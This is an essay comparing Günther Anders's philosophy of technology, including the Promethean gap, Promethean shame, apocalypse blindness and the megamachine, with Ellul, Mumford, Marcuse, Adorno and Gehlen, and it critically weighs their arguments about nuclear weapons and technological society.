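# Günther Anders compared with Ellul, Mumford, Marcuse and other critics of technology

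## Anders's argument and the critics he is compared with

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher who wrote mainly about modern technology and nuclear weapons. He grew up as Günther Stern in Breslau and Hamburg. He took his doctorate under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it), and then studied with Martin Heidegger. Around 1930, as a journalist in Berlin, he began using the pen name Anders ("different"). He fled to Paris in March 1933 and moved in 1936 to the United States, where he spent fourteen years tutoring, lecturing and, for a time, working in a Hollywood costume factory. Dawsey (2004), in *History after Hiroshima*, dates the turn in his thinking to the last years of the Second World War, when he learned of the mass killing of Jews and then of the bombing of Hiroshima. In 1950 he settled in Vienna, where he worked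 as an independent writer until his death.

Anders's main work is *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), which Christopher John Müller translated into English in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. A second volume appeared in 1980. Zill, in *Vom Verschwinden des Menschen*, quotes its preface, where Anders calls both volumes a philosophical anthropology in the age of technocracy. Philosophical anthropology is the German school that asks what distinguishes human beings from other animals. Anders asks what becomes of human beings when their own products have outrun them.

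### The Promethean gap

The weavers who attacked machines in the early industrial period objected to a method of production because it ruined people who made the same goods at home. Anders argues that the danger now lies in the products themselves. Everyone uses them and is their potential victim, so he thinks it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one.

People can make new things without limit, but they cannot remake themselves at the same speed. Anders calls the growing distance the Promethean gap, after Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods for human beings. (The German is *prometheisches Gefälle*, and some translators prefer "gradient" or "discrepancy".) Marxists had already noticed one such lag, that of ideas behind economic conditions. Anders adds four more:

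- **Making and imagining.** People can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do.
- **Doing and feeling.** They can bomb hundreds of thousands to death but cannot mourn them or feel remorse on that scale.
- **Knowledge and conscience.** A bomber pilot told an interviewer that on his flight he had kept thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. Anders tells the story to show how far deed and conscience have come apart.
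- **Device and body.** Machines change constantly, and the body that has to work with them stays as it was.

The list rests on Anders's claim that human faculties, such as making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility, each have their own limit, beyond which they no longer register any increase. He illustrates this with deliberately crude figures, saying that people can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent of one at most. He also holds that making and thinking can expand more or less at will, imagination much less, and feeling hardly at all.

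Anders does not regard this inequality as a defect in itself, since the faculties serve different functions in life and equal capacities would probably be a biological disadvantage. It becomes a problem when the gap grows so large that the faculties no longer deal with the same objects. In older moral conflicts, such as duty against inclination, a person at least felt the pull of both sides. Anders contrasts this with the man who could work in an extermination camp and be a good father at home, with no struggle between the two.

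Anders rejects the objection that this gap is just the familiar difference between abstract thought, which ranges widely, and perception, which takes in one case at a time. He replies that destroying a city is not a feat of abstraction, and that imagining its destruction is not an act of perception. That seems right, but it does not show that the capacity for feeling is fixed, and Anders admits that he does not know whether it is. If it is, he writes, the situation is hopeless. He therefore asks his readers to attempt "moral stretching exercises", deliberate efforts to imagine and feel more than they are used to, since only the attempt can show whether the capacity can grow.

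Schraube (2005), in *Torturing Things Until They Confess*, finds two causes of the gap in Anders's writings. One is the relative fixity of human emotion and imagination, compared with production, which can always build on what people have made before. The other is the division of labour, which passes work through so many hands that hardly any worker can picture the end product. People could in principle change this second cause, because it is a social arrangement. Writing from a socialist perspective, Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, asks what has happened to capital accumulation, competition and class conflict as explanations of the technology people actually get, if the gap is rooted in the human constitution. Anders tends to cite the human constitution when he explains why no one is exempt from the gap, and the organisation of work when he explains why workers do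 not recognise themselves in what they make, but he never says how much each contributes.

### Promethean shame

The first essay in the 1956 volume is about the gap between device and body. It opens with diary entries from California in March 1942. Anders had gone round a technical exhibition with an acquaintance, T., and noticed that T. hid his hands behind his back and lowered his eyes whenever a complicated machine began to run. Anders took this for shame and named it Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel at being born and imperfect beside the things they manufacture. He thought T. was troubled by his origin, because engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail, while T. came from the old and uncalculated process of birth.

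Anders connects the gap to the shame through the fact that the human body is fixed. He quotes an American air force instructor who told his cadets that the human being was a "faulty construction". Only someone who already judges people by the standards of machines could say this, since nobody constructed the human being. But by those standards the instructor is right. Designers rebuild their machines for every new task, while the rocket engineer has much the same body as the cave dweller. People like to think of themselves as adaptable and of things as rigid, and Anders holds that the reverse is now true. The body becomes a failing that its owner can do nothing about, and on his analysis this helplessness is what produces shame, just as a man with a hunched back is ashamed of it because he cannot help it.

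When Anders read the diary entries aloud, his listeners objected. One said that people had made the machines themselves, so the natural response was pride. Anders answered that 99 per cent of his contemporaries had made no such machines, and that even factory workers handled too small a piece of the process to take pride in the whole. Another listener thought the shame was only a new name for reification, the Marxist term for turning persons into things. But T. was ashamed of *not* being a thing, which Anders considers a further stage, in which people accept that things are superior and regard their own humanity as a fault.

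Anders's reply to a third listener, who had never observed such shame, is less convincing. He says that people hide their shame, often by acting indifferent or bold. This is true of shame in general, but if indifference also counts as a symptom, hardly any behaviour could count against the theory. One man's conduct at one exhibition is also weak evidence for a claim about a whole age.

### Apocalypse blindness

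In the last essay, Anders applies the gap between making and imagining to the atomic bomb. He divides history into three periods, each summed up in a sentence. The first is that all men are mortal. With the death camps it became "all men are killable", and with the bomb "humanity as a whole is killable". The danger was public knowledge in 1956. Albert Einstein had warned of general annihilation, and people read the warning in their newspapers and did not react. Anders calls their condition apocalypse blindness, the inability to grasp that humanity can now destroy itself.

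Anders explains this blindness by the unequal limits of human faculties. People can make the bomb but cannot imagine its effects, and their capacity for fear is more limited still. A person can fear his own death, but he cannot share the mortal fear of ten others, and the thought of the apocalypse leaves him unable to feel fear at all. The blind therefore know what a nuclear war would do, and Anders suspects that they sometimes say "I know" to avoid knowing any more. A president comprehends the bomb no better than a miner does, so the people who control it are never competent to do so. Anders proposes the name "the age of the inability to fear" in place of the "age of anxiety" that journalists of the time liked to speak of.

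He also names a historical cause, the belief in progress. Generations of Europeans had learned to expect that things would keep improving forever, so they could not seriously imagine a bad end. Even people who no longer believed in progress still thought this way.

### General MacArthur and the computer

Most of the cases in the book concern anonymous people, but one is about General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War. Anders introduced it as an identifiable historical event.

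In Anders's account, MacArthur proposed measures at the start of the conflict that might have set off a third world war. His superiors took the decision from him and gave it to an "electric brain", a computer, rather than making it themselves or passing it to someone wiser, because they believed that only objects can be objective. They fed the computer data on the American and enemy economies. Since it could work only with quantities, they entered the destruction of lives and countries as profit or loss and left out the question of whether the war would be just. Within seconds the computer calculated that the war would be a losing business, catastrophic for the American economy.

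Anders grants that the machine's no was very lucky, and more humane than what General MacArthur had wanted. He still calls the episode the most momentous defeat humanity has ever inflicted on itself, because people put the question to a thing and waited for its answer. A yes would have humiliated MacArthur just as surely, since he could act only if the machine's answer was yes. People had declared themselves unfit to decide because they calculate badly, and had left out every part of the problem that nobody could calculate.

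MacArthur later returned to civilian life and became head of an office-machine company. Anders suggests that he took the post for revenge, because there he could give orders to machines. Anders concedes that this guess about motive may be "philosophy fiction", but he presents the story about the computer as fact.

The outline of the story is accurate. MacArthur pressed for a wider war, President Truman dismissed him in April 1951, and in 1952 he became chairman of Remington Rand, which made typewriters and the UNIVAC computer. But historians usually attribute the dismissal to MacArthur's public quarrel with Truman over carrying the war into China, and Anders cites no source for the computer's part in it. Later writers have taken the story from Anders. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* repeats it, and Fuchs retells it in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of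 Technology*, but Fuchs has MacArthur himself feed the data into the computer, which loses the point that others took the decision away from him.

Without documents showing the computer's role, it is safer to treat the episode as a thought experiment than as history. It still shows what a decision procedure leaves out when it accepts only quantities. But it cannot support Anders's further claim that in Korea humanity publicly gave up its responsibility for the first time, because that claim depends on the event having happened.

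### Exaggeration as a method

Anders warns his readers that some of his descriptions are exaggerated. He calls his method "occasional philosophy", a cross between metaphysics and journalism that starts from particular features of the present, and he gives two arguments for overstating these features.

Anders gives two arguments for exaggeration. First, if people's souls lag behind their products, then the changes he wants to describe are half finished, and some will never be complete. An accurate description of the present would show almost nothing of them, so he describes people as if the changes were complete. He compares this to the microscope and the telescope, which also enlarge things to show what the naked eye misses. The second argument concerns the bomb. Because people habitually play it down or avoid mentioning it, a description has to overstate it by as much as everyone else understates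 it.

The comparison with the telescope is slightly too generous to Anders, because an astronomer knows the magnification and Anders seldom says how much he is exaggerating. He does occasionally. After arguing that people envy mass products because each one is replaceable, he adds that it would be a "philosophical exaggeration" to say that everyone positively wishes to exist in many copies. Elsewhere readers have to judge the degree of exaggeration for themselves. The method can justify extending a tendency, but it does not justify reporting that a particular machine settled a particular question, as the MacArthur story does.

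### The other critics

Several of Anders's contemporaries also criticized technological society, and he knew some of them well. Dawsey records that Anders, while in exile in the United States, joined a seminar on human needs with Max Horkheimer, Theodor W. Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, and briefly lived with Marcuse in southern California.

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist and Protestant theologian whose main book on technology is *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*. He asked whether people can still direct a society that chooses all its methods for efficiency.

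Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American historian and critic of cities and machines, asked how rulers came to organise whole societies like machines, and what human purposes this displaced. He answered most fully in the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970).

Like Anders, Marcuse (1898–1979) had studied with Heidegger. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he asked why advanced industrial society meets so little opposition from the people it dominates.

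Horkheimer (1895–1973) and Adorno (1903–1969) led the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who drew on Marx and Freud. In their book *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), the two men asked why the effort to free people from fear through reason had ended in a new barbarism.

Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976), a conservative German philosopher and sociologist, belonged to the school of philosophical anthropology. *Der Mensch* (1940), his main work, examines how an animal as poorly equipped by nature as the human being survives.

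## What drives technology: Ellul, Mumford and Marcuse

Anders describes what happens to people who can no longer keep up with the products they make, but he leaves open why they keep making them. Ellul attributed this to modern societies putting efficiency before everything else, Mumford to rulers' desire for power, and Marcuse to the way technical arrangements serve whoever already dominates.

### Ellul and the most efficient method

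Ellul defines technique, in the 1964 English edition quoted by EBSCO, as all the methods, in whatever field, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency" for their stage of development. The term covers much more than machinery, and can include a filing system or a propaganda campaign.

Ellul argues in *The Technological Society* that nobody really chooses between two methods once someone has measured their results. The more efficient method prevails whatever anyone prefers, just as four is greater than three. He calls this automatism and remarks that a machine could make the selection just as well.

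Ellul argues that older ways of doing things disappear because people who rely on custom, talent or moral conviction lose to competitors who use technique. For example, he thinks appeals to culture or religion are useless against propaganda and only counter-propaganda works. A person can therefore win only by adopting the technical method and giving up his freedom of choice.

Ellul also claims that technique grows by itself, and he states two laws: technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and it tends to proceed geometrically, because each new technique can combine with existing ones. The internal-combustion engine, for example, made both the car and the submarine possible. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, although Ellul does not estimate how many combinations are useful.

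Techniques also create problems that only more technique can solve. Households installed waste-disposal units in their kitchen sinks, and the waste polluted the rivers. Engineers then had to purify the water for drinking by using bacteria, which need a lot of oxygen, so someone had to find a way to oxygenate rivers. Nobody planned this sequence. Individual inventors matter little in Ellul's account, since almost anyone who works on a problem at the right stage will find the solution.

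Ellul's argument is weakest where he likens choosing between methods to comparing three and four. Numbers have one order, but a method is efficient only for some purpose, and the fastest method may not be the cheapest or the safest. Ellul notices this when he discusses firms that gave up high output for steadier output. He replies that they had merely found the old method less efficient from another point of view, but someone had to choose that point of view.

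Ellul's evidence about capitalism raises the same difficulty. He reports that companies buy patents to keep new machines out of use, and that in 1933 machines already running in England's largest glass factory were bought and destroyed. He concludes that capitalism obstructs technique and technique will eventually crush it. The simpler conclusion is that owners sometimes reject the more efficient method because it would cost them money. Automatism describes people already competing over efficiency, but it does not explain who sets the terms of the competition.

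### What can be done must be done

Ellul thinks modern societies treat it as an axiom that "what can be produced must be produced". When a trade union leader said that productivity was a social scourge in a recession, he met strong protest, because he had put a personal judgement before the axiom. In later editions Ellul added a remark by the French politician Jacques Soustelle about the atomic bomb, made in May 1960: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Ellul calls this a master phrase for all technical evolution.

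Ellul's fullest example is the police. People welcome better detection methods because they expect the police to use them only on criminals. But to be sure of catching criminals, the police need to know what everyone is doing. In 1951 the Paris police kept "suspect files" on anyone they had ever suspected of anything, even if no legal proceedings had followed. Ellul insists that the surveillance follows from perfecting the method, not from a wicked decision by any party or government.

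This is persuasive as a description of a tendency, but it does not always hold. Legislatures have sometimes restricted such files, as France itself did with its data protection act of 1978.

In *Tecnica, megamacchina e natura ibrida dell'uomo*, Comunale (2025) finds a version of the maxim in Anders's second volume, where whatever is technically possible counts as obligatory. Anders also parodies Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that could hold for everyone. In his version, people must act on principles that could be those of the apparatus they belong to, or will belong to.

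Comunale thinks Ellul and Anders are surprisingly close. Both describe a technical order that absorbs nature, society and the individual, and think that technical power has grown faster than the capacity to take responsibility for it. But she finds that Ellul describes a social environment that produces conformity and a loss of meaning, while Anders describes a person who feels obsolete, a feeling he calls Promethean shame. Their versions of the maxim differ in the same way. Ellul explains how police forces and factories behave whatever their staff feel, while Anders describes a command that people have come to accept as their duty.

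### Two kinds of megamachine

Mumford thought that the first great machine consisted of people. In *The Myth of the Machine* he describes how the kings of Egypt and Mesopotamia organised huge numbers of labourers into disciplined gangs, with overseers and scribes to pass down orders and keep records. Such gangs built the pyramids with very simple tools. Mumford called this kind of organisation the megamachine, and he believed that modern states had rebuilt it with far better equipment. He attributed it to rulers' desire for power. Engines cannot be its original cause if, as he argued, people were working as the parts of a machine thousands of years before the steam engine.

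Anders starts with devices. According to Comunale's account of the second volume, Anders holds that apparatuses expand without internal limit and keep joining up, so fewer and fewer machines are independent and every device becomes part of something larger. The eighteenth-century physician La Mettrie wrote that man *is* a machine, but Anders says that to fit in, people now have to turn themselves into machines or parts of machines.

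Anders concludes that the larger the whole becomes, the more its parts suffer when it fails. Each part therefore needs what he calls an iron ration, enough independence to last until the whole is running again. (A hospital's emergency generator would be an example.) He adds that a megamachine must be the right size, because it does not work if it is too small and becomes ungovernable if it is too large.

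Mumford and Anders mean different things by "megamachine". Mumford's has a ruler who gives the orders and benefits from them, whereas in Anders's the people in charge are parts like everyone else.

It is unclear whether Anders took the word from Mumford. Comunale discusses Anders's use of it at length without mentioning Mumford. Mumford's two volumes came out before Anders's second volume, but Anders's book collects essays of different dates, so the order of publication does not show whether he did.

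Ellul's position is clearer, and Comunale gets it wrong. She quotes a definition of the megamachine as a completely organised society in which people are the gears, and presents it as Ellul's own. But in *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) attributes this idea to Mumford and to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and then rejects it. He grants that the institutions of Babylon may have looked like a mechanism, but says that life beneath them was quite different. Modern society, he argues, is also full of "short circuits, jammings, chaos". In his view, the technological system operates inside society as a machine operates in nature, using what is there without turning all of it into machinery.

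Anders claims that the distinction between technical and social forms is obsolete, while Ellul insists on keeping it. Ellul also objects that if the ancient empires were already megamachines, the growth of technology cannot explain megamachines. But Mumford would have agreed, because that is his argument for explaining them by power instead.

### Marcuse on domination and needs

Marcuse also starts from power, but he looks for it in the way people reason about technical questions. He uses the term "technological rationality" for reasoning that presents domination as mere technical efficiency. When a manager says that the assembly line requires a certain speed, a worker who objects seems to be arguing with the machinery rather than the manager. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse adds that social interests shape the design of technology as well as its use. A free society could therefore develop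 a different technology, designed to reduce toil and conflict.

Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, rejected that conclusion in 1968. Borrowing from Gehlen, he argued that technology extends what the human body does, such as moving, sensing and calculating, so any society will need roughly the same kind of technology. Marcuse never described his alternative in enough detail to answer this. But his claim about design could still hold without that alternative, because engineers can use the same knowledge to build assembly lines that give workers more control or less.

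The other half of Marcuse's theory concerns needs. He calls a need false when particular interests have imposed it on people to keep them subordinate, and he thinks that satisfying such needs makes people loyal to the system. He had discussed the subject with Anders long before, at a seminar on needs that both attended in exile. The afterword to *Gut, dass wir einmal die hot potatoes ausgraben* (2022), a collection of Anders's letters edited by Reinhard Ellensohn and Kerstin Putz, dates the seminar to 1942. Anders gave a paper there, and the playwright Bertolt Brecht and the composer Hanns Eisler also joined the discussion. Anders's theses for the seminar, dated 25 August, cover needs, culture and values.

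Marcuse came back to the question in September 1955, after reading the last part of Anders's essay on radio and television. He was enthusiastic but wondered whether the culture industry, even if thoroughly dishonest, might also be the truth in some sense. It was, he wrote, the by-product of a society that satisfied the needs of the masses on an ever larger scale, including real material needs as well as false ones.

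Anders explains conformity mainly by what devices and broadcasts do to people. Marcuse argues that people also conform because they get something they really need in return, which they are not foolish to value. This is a good objection to Anders, because a critic who only exposes the broadcasts as false has not given people a reason to give up the other things they get.

Marcuse was closer to Anders in his view of television than his theory suggests. In March 1956, while advising Anders on how to answer a hostile reviewer, he mentioned in passing the question of whether people could put television to better use, and added "I doubt it".

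### Products before ownership

Marx had called the economy humanity's fate, but Anders thought technology was, so the things people produce matter more to him than who owns the factories. Dawsey describes a further break with Marxism. Many Marxists thought that workers learned solidarity in the factory, but Anders called the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist" and described what happened to workers there as *Gleichschaltung*, the Nazi term for bringing institutions into line. He did not think this training in conformity depended much on propaganda. By 1980, as Ellensohn and Putz explain, he held that ideology had passed into the devices themselves.

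Ellul argued similarly against the French Marxist Henri Lefebvre, who held that technology could become a social force only through a class of technocrats. Ellul answered that everyone takes part in the technological system, at every level, and that no technician claims to rule. He also thought that the system had absorbed capitalism, so Marx's analysis of the commodity no longer explained much.

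The Soviet Union is the best evidence for their view. It abolished private ownership of industry and still built assembly lines and hydrogen bombs, and a hydrogen bomb does the same damage whoever owns it. But ownership also affects which products people make. A broadcaster that sells advertising has reasons to make different programmes from one funded by a licence fee. Anders partly recognised this. As Fuchs points out, he criticised commercial broadcasters for treating their audience as consumers, and he described the listener as a homeworker who, absurdly, pays for the equipment he works with.

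Marcuse, like Anders, lost faith in the workers. In a letter of December 1956, after the Hungarian uprising, he asked why the working class had to be revolutionary by definition. In December 1967 he complained that American workers were beating up young opponents of the Vietnam War and defending a policy that guaranteed their jobs. The two men disagreed more about the cause. Marcuse's 1967 letter points to what workers stood to lose, while Anders points to what their work has made of them. Even on this they could agree to some extent, since in 1978 Marcuse told Anders that Anders's planned chapter on the obsolescence of work was "almost the key to the whole".

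### Does Anders treat technology as an agent?

Anders's second volume describes technology as the subject of history, with human beings as its servants. Comunale objects that this gives technology a will and purposes of its own. She thinks Anders's megamachine comes close to a doctrine of the last days and leaves out history and political conflict. Dawsey suggests that Anders may be guilty of fetishism, which in Marx means crediting things with powers that belong to relations between people. He asks what social force could resist mechanisation if mechanisation, and not capitalism, is the cause of the trouble.

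Fuchs, by contrast, reads Anders as saying that society and technology shape each other. People build the contradictions of their society into their devices, and the devices then affect society in ways that nobody can fully predict. Fuchs also cites Anders's demand that a philosophy of technology find the point at which "yes" to technology should turn into scepticism or a plain "no". Anders would have no reason to look for such a point if he thought that technology determined everything.

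Anders's writing supports both readings. His claim that apparatuses strive to merge can be restated without treating machines as agents: the managers of a power station need fuel, customers and a grid, so they have good reason to bring all of these under common control. This version keeps what Anders observed, but it raises Dawsey's questions about who the managers are and whom they answer to. Anders's wording is therefore a harmful exaggeration, because it leaves out the people whose decisions most need explaining. Fuchs shows that Anders knew society shapes technology, but not that he made much use of the point when he wrote about the megamachine.

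Comunale also directs her objection at Ellul, but it is weaker against him. Ellul says that technique pursues no end and develops in a purely causal way. He weakens his case by calling it "a blind force and more clear-sighted than the best human intelligence", but he usually supplies a mechanism, such as competition or the combination of earlier techniques, that doesn't require technology to intend anything.

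### What resistance remains

John Wilkinson, Ellul's translator, denies that Ellul was a determinist, since things could have gone otherwise and there are other ways out, though nobody wants them. Ellul did not expect much from regulation. According to The New Atlantis (2015), he argued in an essay for a conference on technology that technique as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could still govern individual technologies. Wilkinson says that for Ellul, as a Christian, the most revolutionary act was to bear witness to what was happening. Ellul's later distinction between the system and society leaves somewhat more room, since the system has not organised every part of life.

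Mumford was more hopeful, because a megamachine made of people stops working when enough of them refuse to play their parts. He ended his second volume by saying that the gates of the technocratic prison would open as soon as people chose to walk out. This understates the difficulty, since those who walk out first usually suffer for it.

Marcuse held on to the idea of revolution. He no longer expected it to come from the workers and looked to students instead, though in the letter of December 1967 he wondered what would become of them once they needed jobs.

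Anders gave up the idea. Marx had written that philosophers had only interpreted the world and that the point was to change it, and Anders replied that the first task now was to preserve it. He proposes refusing particular products. Comunale thinks such ethical alarm is too weak to affect global infrastructures. Refusing one weapon is at least a more definite aim than transforming society, but someone has to be able to enforce the refusal, and Anders does not say who. At the end of 1967, just back from Copenhagen, where he had sat on Bertrand Russell's tribunal on American war crimes in Vietnam, he wrote to Marcuse that one had to go on trying even when one was almost certain that it was in vain.

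## Human limits and nuclear war

Anders wanted people to refuse some of their products because their imagination could not keep up with what they made. Gehlen also thought human beings were deficient, but he saw technology as the remedy.

### Gehlen's deficient being

Gehlen describes the human as a deficient being (*Mängelwesen*), an animal so poorly equipped that it needs tools and institutions to survive. It has no fur, claws or fangs, its young are helpless for years, and it has few instincts to guide it. Since it does not fit any one environment, it has to change whatever conditions it finds. Anyanwu, in *Jacques Ellul and Arnold Gehlen on the Anthropology of the Natural*, connects this idea with Plato's *Protagoras*, in which the other animals receive all the gifts and Prometheus steals fire for human beings because nothing else remains for them. Anders named his Promethean gap after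 the same myth.

Gehlen says that tools strengthen, replace or relieve human organs. A stone in the hand strengthens the fist, a coat replaces missing fur, and a cart relieves the back. An aeroplane does all three, since it replaces the wings people lack, flies better than any bird and spares its passengers the effort of walking. Institutions such as law and marriage also bring relief, because they settle in advance how people should behave, and people, whose instincts are weak, need not work it out each time. Gehlen therefore valued stable institutions and worried about anyone who weakened them.

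One difficulty for Gehlen's account is that the human body evolved among tools. Stone tools go back at least 2.6 million years, and *Homo sapiens* only about 300,000. Weak teeth and jaws may be a result of cutting and cooking food rather than the reason people began to do so. If so, technology helped produce the lack that Gehlen thinks it makes up for.

### From animals to machines

Anders began with a position close to Gehlen's, ten years before Gehlen's *Der Mensch*. In a lecture in Frankfurt, probably in early 1930, he argued that humans, unlike animals, belong to no particular world. He called this condition unworldliness (*Weltfremdheit*). *Unworldliness* (Bolin 2024) explains that Anders distinguished living things by how firmly they are bound to their surroundings. A plant stays where it has taken root. An animal moves about but needs only what its world already contains, and a migratory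 bird knows its route without learning it. The world does not match human needs in this way, so people build a second world on top of the first and can always rebuild it.

Bolin calls this creature a "being of lack", which is almost Gehlen's term. Anders and Gehlen drew on the same school, so the resemblance does not show that either borrowed from the other. Helmuth Plessner, one of the school's founders, had written in 1928 that human beings are artificial by nature. Anders told him in a 1977 letter that "without you my philosophical development is unimaginable".

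Even in 1930, Anders was asking what it is like to be such an animal, whereas Gehlen asks how it survives. Anders thought being free meant being bound to nothing specific, and he regarded this freedom as a pathology. *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*, an essay on Anders in the journal *Historical Materialism*, finds a "shame of origin" in this early work, the shame of a being that discovers it did not create itself. When Anders watched his acquaintance T. hide his hands from the machines in 1942, he already had a theory of why people might be ashamed of having been born.

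Exile in the United States led Anders to stop comparing people with animals. He came to think the comparison was out of date, because people now live among light-bulb factories and radio sets rather than bees, crabs and chimpanzees.

This reverses Gehlen's argument. A coat makes up for the fur that humans lack compared with bears, but a better calculating machine only makes humans slower by comparison. *Manchevolezza e tecnica* (Tognin, 2024), a thesis on the two philosophers, draws a related contrast. Gehlen's humans build an artificial habitat because their bodies are weak, while Anders's humans try to alter their bodies to come as close as possible to the machine, through what Anders called "human engineering".

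Gehlen and Anders could both be right, because they have different human shortcomings in mind. Gehlen's three functions apply best to strength, warmth and movement. A crane makes up for weak arms whatever its operator feels, but it is hard to think of a tool that makes up for a limited capacity for remorse. Relief can even make this shortcoming worse, since a bomber spares its crew the effort and the sight of killing. Gehlen knew that technology was "life-fostering, and at the same time life-destroying", as Anyanwu quotes him, but he did not conclude that people had become unequal to their own tools.

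### The quarrel over Gehlen

Anders and Adorno fell out over Gehlen in 1963, though not over his theory. On 11 June, Adorno and Gehlen took part in a televised discussion in Vienna, and Anders was in the audience. Gehlen pointed Anders out to Adorno, who went over to greet Anders. Anders snubbed Gehlen, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933 and held a chair in Vienna from 1940 to 1945.

Adorno complained that the snub had affected him too. He wrote that everything in Gehlen came from a "radical darkening", and that he could talk to Gehlen better and more seriously than to countless people of moderately progressive views. Anders agreed that Gehlen was far superior to such people in intellect and taste, but asked since when gloom was a merit and intellectual power made guilt disappear. Adorno replied that he avoided people who had done vile things, but that Gehlen was a more complicated case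 and indignation was not enough. He said he did not much care whose hand he shook, as long as nothing from it stuck to the paper he wrote on.

Anders refused to talk to Gehlen because they had so much in common. A real conversation might develop and give the impression of a shared humanity, which Anders thought should not arise until Gehlen seriously revised his view of the past. He did not treat every former enemy this way. He was friends with Bodo Manstein, a doctor who had been an enthusiastic parachutist in Hitler's war and was now wearing himself out campaigning against nuclear weapons.

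### A weapon without a purpose

Anders argues that the atomic bomb, unlike an ordinary tool, does not serve a purpose outside itself. In *The Second Death*, Pollmann summarises his reasoning that even the bomb's smallest possible effect would be greater than any political or military end. A war that destroyed everyone would leave nobody to enjoy the victory.

Anders's claim is not true of every nuclear weapon. The American government dropped two bombs in August 1945 to make Japan surrender, and Japan surrendered within days, although historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed. The claim fits a full exchange of hydrogen bombs much better.

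The harder objection is about deterrence. Governments say they keep the bomb so that nobody will use it, in which case the threat has a purpose even if the explosion would have none. Anders replies that owning the bomb is already a way of acting. Schraube, in *Anders, Günther*, quotes Anders's rule that people should have only things whose built-in principles of action they could adopt as their own. The principle built into a hydrogen bomb is mass killing, so a government that keeps one has accepted mass killing as something it might do.

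This is a strong moral argument, but it does not show that deterrence fails. Someone who believes that the bomb has prevented a third world war can admit that keeping it is shameful and still support keeping it. To answer that person, Anders has to show that the danger will not go away.

### The last age

Anders argues that the possibility of humanity destroying itself, which began in 1945, is permanent. People cannot unlearn how to build the bomb, so even after complete disarmament they could start again. As Mosshammer (2012) explains in *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders*, Anders therefore sees this as the final stage of humanity, however long it lasts. An asteroid could always have ended human history, but Grandjean (2008) stresses in *La condition atomique* that humanity has now become mortal by its own doing.

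In *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (English translation, 2019), Anders compares life under the nuclear threat with the situation of the first Christians. They too believed they were living in a last interval, which he calls a *Frist*, or limited period of grace. But they expected the kingdom of God to follow the catastrophe, and revolutionaries later expected a classless society to follow the revolution. Believers in progress expected the kingdom without any catastrophe. Anders asks his readers to imagine the opposite, a "naked apocalypse" with nothing after it.

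Anders also uses the comparison to answer people who found the delay reassuring. When the end did not come, Christians explained that it took time. In the atomic age, he says, people treat the delay as proof that they have passed the exam and can live with the bomb. He compares humanity to passengers on a sleigh racing unstoppably towards an abyss, whose situation is catastrophic even before they fall. The image assumes without argument that humanity cannot stop, when governments can in fact slow down.

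Humanity's prospects also depend on how the risk changes over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a war that ends humanity is 1 per cent a year. If it never falls, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost none of lasting a thousand years. If people manage to halve the risk every ten years, their chance of never suffering such a war stays above 80 per cent. The threat is permanent in both cases, as Anders says, but in the second the catastrophe will probably never happen.

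Anders wanted people to prolong the interval indefinitely. In his *Ten theses on Chernobyl* (2014), a talk he wrote for a congress of physicians in 1986, he calls his audience "contemporaries of the end times" and says they have a duty not to become contemporaries of the end of time.

### Learning to be afraid

Anders thinks that people fail to act because they cannot imagine what they have made, so he begins with the imagination. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his instruction to "have the courage to be afraid" and his parody of the biblical commandment, "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself."

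Anders gave an example in a parable about Noah. Nobody has listened to Noah's warnings, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes out into the street. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that they have died, and that it happened tomorrow. He is mourning them now because nobody will be left to do it after the flood. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the story will turn out to be false.

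One worry is that frightened people often hide or demand more weapons. Anders anticipated this in his *Theses for the Atomic Age*, where he asks for a fear *for* future generations that drives people into the streets instead of under cover. He does not explain there how to produce this kind of fear without the other. His parable has the same gap, because the carpenter is only one man in a crowd.

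### Auschwitz and Hiroshima

Anders treated the death camps and the atomic bomb as parts of one history. In both, many people did small, often ordinary jobs that together killed on a scale none of them could picture. After flying over the ruins of Berlin in 1953, he wrote that "the vast guilt buries itself under its consequences" (quoted in Pollmann), meaning that it becomes harder to see who is guilty as the number of victims grows.

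Anders explored two cases through letters. He wrote to Claude Eatherly, who had flown the weather plane ahead of the Hiroshima bomber. *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes the mission as at first a flight much like any other for Eatherly, but he later attempted suicide several times and spent time in psychiatric institutions. Anders called him "guiltlessly guilty" because others had used him as a part in a machine. Anders also wrote an open letter to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf had organised the deportation of Jews to the camps. He saw Eatherly as Adolf Eichmann's opposite, because Eatherly felt responsible despite being part of the machinery, which Eichmann had used as an excuse.

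Eatherly is a doubtful witness, however. In 1964 the journalist William Bradford Huie disputed that guilt over Hiroshima had caused Eatherly's breakdown. Anders made Eatherly into a symbol while the facts were still uncertain.

The main objection is that linking the Holocaust to the atomic bombings blurs the differences between them. The Nazis' aim was to kill every Jew they could reach, whereas the American government wanted Japan to surrender and stopped the killing when it did. Many of the Nazis' victims also died in mass shootings by men who could see the people they were killing. Distance and the division of labour do not explain those murders, and an account that starts from machinery leaves little room for antisemitism.

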